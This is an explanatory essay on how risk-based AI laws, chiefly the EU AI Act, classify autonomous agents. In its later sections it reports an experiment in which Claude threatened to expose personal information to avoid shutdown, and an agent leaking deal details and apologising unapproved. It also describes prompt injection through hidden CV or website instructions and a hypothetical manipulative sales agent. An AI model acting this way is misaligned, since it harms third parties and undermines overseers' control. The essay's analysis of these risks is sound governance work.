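# How risk-based AI regulation should classify autonomous AI agents

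## How risk-based AI laws sort systems, and what makes an agent different

Risk-based AI regulation sorts AI systems into legal categories, called risk tiers, by how much harm they could do, and puts heavier duties on the people responsible for the more dangerous systems. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which covers systems ranging from spam filters to border control tools. Legislators settled most of its tiers before AI agents were a common product. An agent is, roughly, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by operating other software. Lawyers, researchers and officials disagree about where in the Act agents belong.

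A law can sort AI systems in roughly three ways. The most common is by use. Software that screens job applicants then carries strict duties, while much the same software recommending films carries almost none. This is easy to apply because a regulator needs only a description of what the product is for, but it works badly for a product with no particular purpose. A law can instead sort by a property of the system, such as how it works, what it readily produces, or how far it acts without a person approving each step. The property stays the same however the customer uses the product, but someone has to define and measure it. The third way is by the capability of the underlying model, the large trained network on which many different products run. The developer of a very capable model then has the same duties whether the eventual product books flights or helps to run a power station.

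The AI Act uses all three, in very unequal amounts.

### The tiers of the EU AI Act

Article 3(1) defines an AI system broadly. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the definition covers machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy", have explicit or implicit objectives, and infer from their input how to generate outputs, including decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent easily meets every part of this definition. But once the Act covers a system, the system's autonomy does little to determine its risk category, because no entry in the main list of high-risk uses depends on how autonomous the system is.

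Duties then depend on a party's role. A provider develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. According to a guide for executives in the National Law Review, most companies are deployers for most of their systems, while providers carry most of the regulatory burden. A company can also take on the provider's duties under Article 25 if it substantially modifies a system or turns it to a high-risk use.

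Article 5 bans the practices in the highest risk tier. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Most of these are uses, but the ban on manipulation covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's decisions in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so a provider can break it without meaning to.

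The newest ban, added by an amending regulation of July 2026 called the Digital Omnibus on AI, goes further. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate imagery of real people without their consent. A provider violates the ban if the system is meant to produce such output, or if its design, training or capabilities make that output a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and it lacks adequate safeguards. The second test applies to a property of the system, regardless of what the provider intended. EU legislators evidently can write rules this way, but here they knew exactly what the forbidden output looks like, and nobody has as clear a description of harmful agent behaviour.

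The Act focuses on high-risk systems, and Article 6 gives two routes into that tier. One covers AI that is itself a product regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, such as software in a medical device or a lift. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Under recital 7, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, and systems meant solely for automation, convenience or user assistance have none. However, the definition still includes components whose failure would endanger people or property, so an agent that only automates tasks could still qualify. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where sectoral law mainly governs and only a few of the AI Act's own articles apply.

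The other route matters more for agents. *Annex III*, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Its entries cover systems "intended to be used" for a specific task, such as evaluating exam results or setting a person's credit score. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and the Commission interprets these in light of how the provider presents the product as a whole.

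Under Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III area can avoid the high-risk tier if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A system that profiles people never qualifies, and a provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. Keeping a human in the loop does not by itself exempt a system. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft high-risk guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a factor in deciding which systems are high-risk. The draft is not binding, and the Commission had not adopted a final version when that article appeared.

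Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, put the system through a conformity assessment, keep records, monitor it after sale and report incidents. Deployers have their own duties, including human oversight and keeping logs. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, compared with €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices.

The transparency duties of Article 50 come below this tier. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system, synthetic content must carry a machine-readable mark, and deepfakes must be labeled. All other systems are minimal risk, and the Act requires little for them beyond measures to support staff AI literacy.

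The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many different systems. All their providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities, must also evaluate the models, conduct adversarial testing, report incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate other models on the basis of capability or impact. The legal standard changes as models advance, because it refers to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

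Another defined category, the general-purpose AI system, falls between the model and the finished product. It runs on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. Most office agents would fit the definition very well, but the category has no risk tier of its own.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, which were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. Its recitals blame late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. These are the dates now in force, from the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, and from the Legal 500 article:

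| Category | What brings a system or model into it | Start of application |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | A practice in Article 5 | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the new ban on intimate and child abuse imagery |
| High-risk, Annex III | A provider's intended purpose that matches a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, Annex I | Status as a regulated product or safety component | 2 August 2028 |
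| Transparency duties | Contact with people, or synthetic content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking content from systems already on the market |
| General-purpose models | Generality; for systemic risk, high-impact capabilities | 2 August 2025; Commission fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

Under a transitional rule, a system on the market before its high-risk date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rule could matter a good deal for agents, because vendors tend to replace the underlying model often. If a new model counts as a significant change in design, most agents will soon lose the exemption. If it does not, an agent launched in 2027 could stay outside the high-risk duties while becoming far more capable.

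### Colorado and the discriminatory decision

Some laws build their strictest category around unfair decisions about individuals, and Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the leading American example. It dealt with AI in decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Its "high-risk" systems were those that made such a decision or were a "substantial factor" in it, as quoted in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Developers and deployers would have owed a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. But Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so the 2024 Act will not take effect, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by xAI delays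 it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It drops both the high-risk label and the duty of care. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, regulates technology that processes personal data and is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision about a consumer in one of seven domains, such as employment, lending or insurance. The consumer gets notice and, after an adverse outcome, an explanation and a chance of human review. General chat tools are exempt if nobody markets or configures them for such decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids that use. Both versions are modelled on the case of a person who loses a job or a loan because of a score. An agent that empties a company's account or breaks into a supplier's server does harm without making such a decision.

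### What an agent does

These categories best fit products that take an input and return an output, such as a system that scores a CV for somebody to act on. An AI agent takes the actions itself, using tools or other software over several steps to reach a goal someone has given it.

In practice, an agent works in a loop. It receives a goal, usually in ordinary language, and a language model turns the goal into a plan. The agent then carries out a step of the plan by calling a tool, such as a web browser, an email account, a payment service or a program it has just written. The result goes back into the model, which revises the plan if something has failed or a better route has appeared. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, it runs out of time or money, or a person stops it.

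Along the way, the agent may deal with agents that belong to other firms and pursue other goals. Two or more agents whose actions affect one another make up a multi-agent system, whoever runs them. The AI Act has no tier for such interactions, though its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems".

Some agents finish in a minute, while others plan over long horizons. Some wait for approval before every email and others report once a week, and the deployer can often change this setting. In all of them, a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps, which makes agents awkward for a law that classifies systems by use. A provider can describe the kinds of goal it has in mind, but it usually can't list in advance the steps an agent will take, including sending emails and spending money.

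### The office agent

Suppose a firm buys a general-purpose agent that the vendor advertises for everyday office work. The firm gives the agent an email account, a budget and logins for suppliers' ordering portals. A manager then tells it to cut supply costs by 10% this quarter.

Nobody tells the office agent how to do its task. It might read a year of invoices, find that packaging and cleaning account for most of the spending, and ask four packaging companies for quotes. Two of them answer through sales agents of their own. The office agent offers these agents a longer contract in return for a lower price. When one refuses, the office agent splits the order and uses part of its budget to prepay a rival in return for a discount. By the time the manager reads a summary on Friday, the firm may have several new contracts.

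This use falls under no Annex III area, since the list includes neither purchasing nor bargaining. The nearest entries, on creditworthiness and employment, concern natural persons, and these suppliers are companies. The European Commission's worked examples for the employment area include a tool that plans corporate travel, which the Commission does not classify as high-risk because it supports logistics and budgeting. Buying cardboard looks similar. Annex I does not cover this use either, since office software of this kind is neither a regulated product nor a safety component. Article 50 applies when a human salesperson reads the agent's emails, because that person must be told that an AI system is writing, but if the supplier's own agent reads them, there is no person to inform. The developer of the underlying model has its own duties, which do not depend on what the agent is doing.

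Now the manager tells the same agent to rank 200 applicants for a warehouse job. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates, and the Commission treats automated ranking as high-risk even where recruiters can override it. The full set of high-risk duties applies from 2 December 2027, subject to the transitional rule. If the vendor offered the agent for use in hiring, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system. Otherwise, the firm may have become the provider by using the agent that way.

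The model, tools and degree of autonomy are the same in both cases. If anything, the agent does less on its own when it ranks applicants, since it produces a list for a person to read, while the purchasing agent spends money and negotiates unattended. A defender of the Act can reply that hiring should be treated more strictly because biased software can shut a person out of work, whereas a firm that overpays for cardboard can look after itself. That is a good argument when the agent only buys cardboard, but it gets weaker as the agent's budget and access grow.

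Both uses can also occur in one task. If the agent finds that self-employed cleaners would cost less than the cleaning company, it might rank twelve of them. The Commission counts a platform's tool for ranking self-employed service providers as high-risk under point 4(a), along with a recruitment agency's tool for shortlisting contractors who are natural persons. (Colorado's employment domain is narrower and covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship.) So the agent may have entered a high-risk use partway through a purchasing task, on an instruction that mentioned only costs. Yet classification under Annex III depends on what the provider intended, and neither the vendor nor the manager intended the agent to rank anybody.

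## The view that existing categories already cover agents

One reply to the case of the cleaners is that it raises a question about responsibility but doesn't require new categories. On this view, ranking job candidates is a high-risk use whether a person, a script or an agent initiated it. The European Commission takes roughly this position, as do several lawyers and standards experts who advise companies on compliance. A client note from the law firm Steptoe, *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law*, describes agents as already subject to extensive EU regulation, including data protection and cybersecurity law. The fullest defence is *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for companies that sell agents.

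### Why the Act has no category for agents

The Act doesn't define "agent", and the draft technical standards that will support the Act don't use it as a category. Nannini and colleagues think legislators did this on purpose, choosing a definition based on function so that nobody would have to rewrite the law whenever engineers found a new way to build AI. On this view, an agent is just one way to build AI, and how the law treats a system should depend on what it does.

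In their working paper, Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine kinds of job, from customer service to clinical work. Most of these agents share the same basic design, but their legal positions differ widely. An agent that suggests diagnoses may count as a medical device and so also fall under medical device law. One that restarts and patches servers is high-risk if it helps to run critical infrastructure, but otherwise probably isn't. One that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties. Nannini and colleagues trace these differences to the domain an agent works in, the kind of external action it takes and whose rights that action affects.

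A tier for agents would group all of these products together, and it is hard to see what duties would suit both the meeting notes and the diagnoses. It would also be hard to decide which products belonged in the tier. If the law attached heavy duties to the word "agent", a vendor could add a confirmation button and argue that its product was no longer an agent.

Defenders of the existing categories think that a system's autonomy should affect the duties that apply to it, not how it is classified. The provider of a high-risk system must consider the system's autonomy when managing risks, and Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to its risks, autonomy and context. Among high-risk systems, an agent that acts unattended would therefore need closer oversight than one that drafts letters for approval.

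This argument seems right against a tier for everything people call an agent, but it works less well against a narrower rule. Autonomy describes how a system behaves, and engineers could produce it with many designs, so a rule about autonomy wouldn't tie the law to one architecture. Annex III also gives little weight to the kind of external action a system takes, although Nannini and colleagues count it among the things that matter most. Two bookkeeping agents with the same stated purpose would be in the same tier even if one could only read the bank account and the other could empty it. Nannini and colleagues can answer that obligations under other EU laws, such as those on payments and cybersecurity, depend on the action, but this defends EU law as a whole and only partly defends the Act's tiers. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) take the opposing view that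 the Act, drafted before agents were widely used, faces significant obstacles in governing them.

### The Commission's answer, step by step

The European Commission gives the official position in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on its help site for companies. The Commission begins by loosely describing an agent as something that receives input from its environment and takes actions that may affect that environment, for instance by issuing function calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something.

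The Commission considers the existing legal definitions sufficient to cover agents. It reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has some kind of interface, which makes the whole an AI system, so the rules for general-purpose models and for systems both apply. It writes "typically" because people use the term "agent" for different kinds of software. For example, a trading program with no general-purpose model would fit the working description, but only the rules for systems would cover it.

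Most agents thus fall under two layers of regulation, often with a different company responsible for each. Nannini and colleagues explain that the company that builds the agent must obtain the model's documentation from its developer and account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management. A company that builds both the model and the agent has both sets of duties.

Supervision follows a similar division. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and regulated products. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to the system and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A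 start-up that builds an agent on somebody else's model generally answers to a national authority.

Some members of the European Parliament doubted that agents were covered at all. In *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that one of them, Sergey Lagodinsky, had warned that the definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions. This worry looks weak given the definition's wording, since a function call that places an order is an output that influences a virtual environment. But being covered does not settle which risk tier an agent belongs in. MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described agents as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems, which have no tier.

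Among the Act's duties, the Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which apply to every AI system whatever its risk tier and may require safeguards at the design stage. These bans suit agents better than most of the Act does because agents choose their own methods. Suppose a sales agent with a renewal target finds that elderly customers pay when it invents a deadline, and some of them lose their savings. Its provider may have broken Article 5 even though no human planned the tactic.

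Transparency duties apply if the provider intends the agent to interact with people or generate content. The high-risk requirements apply, from their postponed dates, if the agent "classifies as a high-risk AI system". The Commission's answer gives no method for deciding whether an agent is high-risk in the hard case, when it has no particular purpose. The Commission's draft high-risk guidelines go a little further, saying that providers of broadly applicable systems should describe all the contexts they intend, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026). The guidelines also count linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose as one system, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

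The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The AI Office is monitoring developments and has invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents. Law firms have sometimes stated the position more firmly. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reported in May that the Commission had expressly confirmed that the Act fully covers agents. Yet in mid-November the Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing agents as one possible subject for its work, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). A few days earlier, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the Commission had proposed consumer rules specifically for software that makes contracts on a person's behalf. So the Commission evidently doesn't believe that the AI Act deals with everything agents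 do, even if it sees no need for a new tier.

### Autonomy as a reason to designate a model

Autonomy is mostly not a factor in the Act's tiers for systems, but it is one in the rules for models, and its inclusion there is probably the best evidence that the Act can deal with very capable agents.

The Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, under myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII. The Act's explanatory text, in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, mentions training data, user numbers and the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". In its answer on agents, the Commission states that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

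Autonomy can be decisive only in a limited sense. The Commission has to weigh the criteria together and find that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the threshold is meant to capture. Autonomy could decide the outcome for a model that was already close to that standard, but giving a weak model a web browser does not make it a systemic risk. The obvious candidate would be a model trained with fairly little compute but unusually good at long tasks with tools.

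The Commission can also update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself and which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. If it decided that planning ability deserved more weight, it could amend the annex without a new law.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns the duties that follow designation into more detailed commitments. The European Commission cites Measure 5.1 and parts of Appendices 1.3.1, 1.3.3 and 3.2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter as dealing with autonomous capabilities and agentic use. When a provider looks for sources of systemic risk, the Code requires it to consider whether the model can operate autonomously and plan over long horizons, what tools the model can reach, how much human oversight there is, and how the model interacts with other AI systems. Among the risks that signatories must always assess is loss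 of control, by which the Code means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

These provisions address agents more directly than anything in Annex III. A developer that follows them has to think about unattended operation and other agents before it releases the model, whatever the eventual product is for. The Commission has also started to use its powers over model developers and has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk.

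There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, the Code has limited legal force. The European Union states in the Omnibus that codes of this kind create no presumption of conformity, so a provider doesn't automatically count as compliant by following one. Second, although the duties themselves are binding, three civil society groups object in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

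The more basic problem is that these duties fall on the model's developer, while other companies often decide how much freedom the agent has. The developer doesn't know that a firm has connected the agent to its bank account and stopped reading the weekly reports. A company that adapts a model for agent work usually doesn't become a model provider either. Nannini and colleagues explain that, under non-binding Commission guidelines, this happens only when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Few companies that build agents will come close to that. So the systemic-risk rules can make the underlying model safer, but they don't classify the agent that a customer runs.

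### An inventory of what the agent can do

Nannini and colleagues propose that providers focus less on how to label an agent and make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems connected to it and the people it affects. A different law may apply to each entry.

A customer service agent, for example, looks up a caller's order history, which is personal data, so data protection law applies. It also talks to the caller, so Article 50 applies. If it can issue refunds, the provider has to look at payment rules too. None of this makes the agent high-risk, but it may fall under Annex III if the company also uses its output in decisions about individuals' credit or insurance. The inventory would reveal this use, which a description such as "customer service assistant" might not.

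The working paper also sketches a way to use the inventory while the agent is running. Software would place each proposed action in a hierarchy of domains, business processes and types of decision, and the action would inherit the legal duties and risk ratings of the categories above it. The software would then combine these with live information, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether a person should approve the action, so the same type of decision might need approval on one occasion and not on another.

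Sorting an agent's individual actions at runtime is sensible, but it is somewhat at odds with the claim that existing categories suffice. The Act expects a provider to settle a product's risk tier before it goes on sale, so runtime sorting looks more like a supplement to that system than an application of it.

There is also a practical difficulty, because a provider can list the tools it gives an agent more easily than the steps the agent will take with them. For a narrow product, a list of tools may be enough. Nannini and colleagues cite an example from the draft cybersecurity standard, in which an email agent should have permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. With so few permissions, the agent's steps are fairly easy to predict. But an agent with a browser, a budget and an outgoing email account can do almost anything a clerk could do from a desk, and it is hard to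 tell from a list of its tools whom it will affect.

In the view of Nannini and colleagues, the provider of such a platform faces a difficult choice between excluding sensitive uses such as employment, credit and healthcare, both in the contract and by technical means, and building the product to the strictest standard that its foreseeable uses would require. If it does neither, a customer's high-risk use could expose it to the duties of a high-risk provider, or at least to a duty to assist. They think the provider should consider what customers will use the agent for and what other uses it can reasonably foresee.

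That advice is prudent, but it may be stricter than the Act. Article 9 requires providers to assess foreseeable misuse only for systems that are already high-risk. Annex III classifies systems by their intended use, and a provider can foresee a high-risk use without intending it.

Nannini and colleagues concede that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements" of the Act. Drift means that an agent's behaviour changes while it is in use, for example because it accumulates memories or adjusts to feedback. The Act allows for changes that the provider anticipated but treats substantial modifications differently. A provider that can't trace how an agent's behaviour has changed can't tell which kind of change has occurred, and can't easily show that the system in use is still the one it assessed.

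The concession is about compliance, so it doesn't refute the view that agents already have a category. A defender can reply that product safety law is supposed to keep products off the market if nobody can show they are safe. How many agents this affects depends on how "untraceable" is interpreted. An agent with fixed memory and a log of every tool call might pass, but one that rewrites its own instructions from week to week probably wouldn't. If many useful agents were like the second, critics would have good grounds to say that some of the Act's duties were written for a different sort of product.

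### Adding to the high-risk list

If an agent causes trouble in a use that Annex III leaves out, defenders of the existing categories can point to the procedure for changing the list, though that procedure is easier to use for some gaps than for others.

Article 7 of the EU AI Act, *Amendments to Annex III*, allows the Commission to add or modify high-risk uses by delegated act. The systems must be intended for use in one of the eight areas in Annex III, and they must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from systems already listed there. The criteria for judging that risk include how far a system acts autonomously and whether a person can override it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7* also lists the system's benefits and whether existing EU law already prevents or substantially reduces the risk.

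The Commission could therefore add agent uses in areas such as employment or critical infrastructure. For instance, it could add the use of software to hire and dismiss contractors without approval, if the present wording doesn't cover it. The Commission couldn't add "autonomous purchasing", because purchasing is not one of the eight areas, and it couldn't add a class of highly autonomous agents regardless of use. Even in a listed area, an agent that lost its owner's money would be a poor candidate, because a company's financial loss is not in itself a harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The more defenders of the existing categories insist that other laws already control agents, the weaker the case for adding an agent use to Annex III.

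Any change beyond this needs the approval of the Parliament and the Council. The European Commission (2025) says that it must review Annex III every year and that it regularly reports to both institutions on whether the Act needs other changes. Under Article 112, those reports must consider new areas for Annex III, which the Commission can propose but only the legislature can add.

That route can be fairly quick. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the final regulation, including the new ban on intimate and child abuse imagery, dates from 8 July 2026. But that ban dealt with a well-known abuse that almost nobody defends. In the same revision, legislators left Article 7 unchanged and created no category for agents. This is weak evidence for or against the view that they endorse the existing categories, because the Omnibus was mostly about delays and simplification.

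### How this view classifies the office agent

On this view the office agent has no single classification that follows from being an agent. Its vendor would make the inventory and look at each part of the job:

| What the agent does | What the inventory records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a year of invoices | Access to the accounts; names and contact details of suppliers' staff | Not high-risk; data protection law applies |
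| Asks suppliers for quotes | Permission to send email; people who may read it | Article 50 notice to those people |
| Places orders and prepays a supplier | Spending power; links to ordering portals; companies affected | Not high-risk; contract and payment law apply |
| Ranks cleaners or job applicants | Personal data; individuals whose work depends on the result | High-risk if intended, under Annex III, point 4(a) |

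The vendor would then probably exclude hiring in the contract and add a technical block that makes the purchasing agent stop and ask when a task involves choosing between people. If the block works, the agent never ranks the cleaners on its own and remains an ordinary office product with transparency duties.

If the manager gets around the exclusion and has the agent rank the 200 applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives a similar warning to companies that create an agent to sift CVs. Normally the original vendor would have to give the firm documentation and technical access, but the Omnibus releases a vendor from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The firm would then have to assess the conformity of an agent that it didn't design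 and may not be able to examine.

That is harsh on the firm, but the classification is clear, and a lawyer could explain it to the manager beforehand. The cleaners' case is harder to classify if the vendor never installed a block. Nannini and colleagues would blame the vendor for not foreseeing the ranking. The vendor could reply, based on the wording of Annex III, that its product was for office work.

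## The view that agents are covered but the duties do not fit them

Suppose the vendor loses that argument and the office agent counts as high-risk. The vendor must then declare how accurate the agent is, examine its data sets for bias and give the firm a way to stop it. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these duties would do much to protect the cleaners. In *Regulating AI Agents*, they accept that the AI Act applies to agents but argue that its duties suit a different kind of product, one with clear boundaries when it goes on sale and fairly stable risks afterwards. They call this a problem of "regulatory fit".

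Their paper builds on *Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet for The Future Society, a non-profit working on AI governance. The report covers how to divide the work of governing agents between companies. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the draft, Staes-Polet (2025) described an agent as a general-purpose model with added software, such as tool access, and so subject to the Act's rules for both models and systems. Model developers would map broad routes to harm, while companies nearer the customer would deal with specific scenarios. Staes-Polet thought model developers had a particular responsibility because of their expertise and resources.

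*Regulating AI Agents* keeps this division of labour but examines whether the duties would work. It considers only high-risk agents that run on a model with systemic risk. Every layer of duties applies to these agents, so they are the most favourable test of the Act. The group could be large, because under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Gardhouse and colleagues read them, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service.

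The argument is untested in practice because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues compare the Act's wording with examples of agents going wrong, and most of those agents wouldn't have been high-risk anyway.

### Performance

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions. This works well for a credit-scoring model, because a lender can compare its predictions with actual repayments. But many agent tasks have no single correct answer. An agent allocating scarce housing assistance, for example, has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. The consistency requirement doesn't help much either, because testers usually measure consistency as variation in the accuracy or robustness figures.

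Agents are also good at some parts of a job and unexpectedly bad at others. In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending machine in its office. Claude found suppliers and managed stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but that success did not carry over to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it later lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

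A competent agent can also choose an unacceptable method. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude worked in a simulated company and learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. An accuracy score would reveal little about this kind of failure.

Robustness is more useful here, because it concerns whether a system behaves well when conditions change, and Article 15 mentions errors arising from interaction with people and other systems. However, the Act's examples of robustness measures are backups and fail-safe plans, and a backup does not help when an agent is running without faults but following a bad plan.

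Article 9 comes closer to fitting agents because it requires providers to manage risks continuously over a system's life. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues cite pricing algorithms that colluded to raise margins at German petrol stations. Each station's software might have looked harmless to its own provider.

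The Code of Practice fills much of this gap at the model level. Signatories have to test models in agent-like setups, use outside evaluators and hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues still think the Code's safeguards work better against a single harmful action than against a strategy that gradually goes wrong.

### Misuse

A criminal can misuse an agent by running one or by hijacking somebody else's. For the firm in the example, hijacking is the more immediate worry. An applicant could hide instructions in a CV for the agent to rank that CV first, or to forward everybody else's. This is called prompt injection. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a case in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code.

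Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, and it lists attacks such as poisoned training data. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) object that the list reflects familiar threats and not prompt injection. This is probably their weakest complaint, because the list also includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which describes a doctored CV fairly well. The list also supplements a general duty that already covers manipulation by outsiders. A one-sentence clarification in a technical standard could settle the point.

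Their worry about harm done through innocent-looking steps is harder to answer. A hijacked financial adviser might give sensible advice in every conversation while steering a customer towards a bad investment over several months. A filter that checks one message at a time would not detect this.

The Code's strictest requirements concern misuse. Developers must assess risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, protect their models from theft, and consider releasing powerful models in stages. These controls can prevent some criminals from getting a model, but they give the developer little influence over how a customer builds the model into an agent. The customer, as a deployer, mainly has to follow the provider's instructions and has no specific duty to anticipate new kinds of hijacking.

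### Privacy

Privacy rules often try to keep information from unauthorized people, but the problem with agents may be that they share information in a context where it doesn't belong. An assistant that books a medical appointment may need to share the patient's medical history with the clinic, but it has no reason to mention her bank balance. In 2025, a start-up's agent disclosed confidential details of a possible acquisition to an outsider, then sent an apology without anybody's approval.

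Article 10 sets data governance duties for "training, validation and testing data sets", including records of the original purpose for collecting any personal data in them. This assumes that most of the important data exist before the product goes on sale. The office agent gathers much of its data afterwards, when it reads the inbox or looks up a supplier, and a later task may have little to do with the data's original purpose.

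Deployers also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires one. The assessment works best if the firm can describe in advance which data the system will process and why, which is hard to do for an agent. But the GDPR also requires firms to review and update the assessment, so a firm that keeps it current could cover much of what Article 10 leaves out. Gardhouse and colleagues judge the AI Act, which was never meant to be the EU's main privacy law, only on how well it supports the GDPR.

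The Code adds little on privacy, which is not among the four risks that signatories must always assess. A developer has to address privacy risks only after finding that they meet the general test for systemic risk.

### Equity, and the rules on bias and transparency

Gardhouse and colleagues use "equity" for two concerns. One is that agents may mostly benefit people with the money and skill to use them. The Act responds mostly by encouraging measures such as accessible design, though it also gives small companies some concrete help. Gardhouse and colleagues count this as a gap, but it is hard to see what a law about product risks could do about unequal access to agents.

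Their other concern, unfair treatment, clearly falls within the Act's scope. Suppose the firm gives the office agent the entire recruitment process. The agent writes the advertisement, searches for candidates, decides how to check their credentials and ranks them. Bias could come from the underlying model. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which language models disadvantaged candidates by gender and race when screening CVs. Bias could also come from the agent's own choices, for instance if it checks credentials on a professional networking site that older warehouse workers seldom use.

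The rules on bias, data governance and transparency are much better at catching the bias in the model:

| Rule | What it catches in the hiring agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10: data governance | Bias in the data sets used to train, validate and test the system | Bias from data the agent gathers at work, and perhaps from the underlying model's training data |
| Article 13: information for deployers | Known limitations, and differences in performance between groups | Effects of tools the firm adds later, and failures nobody tested for |
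| Article 27: fundamental rights impact assessment | Likely harms to particular groups, if the deployer is a public body or provides public services | Hiring by most private employers, and changes in behaviour that nobody notices |
| Article 50: transparency | The fact that a candidate is talking to an AI system | Whether the agent treats the candidate fairly, and what it does with her data |

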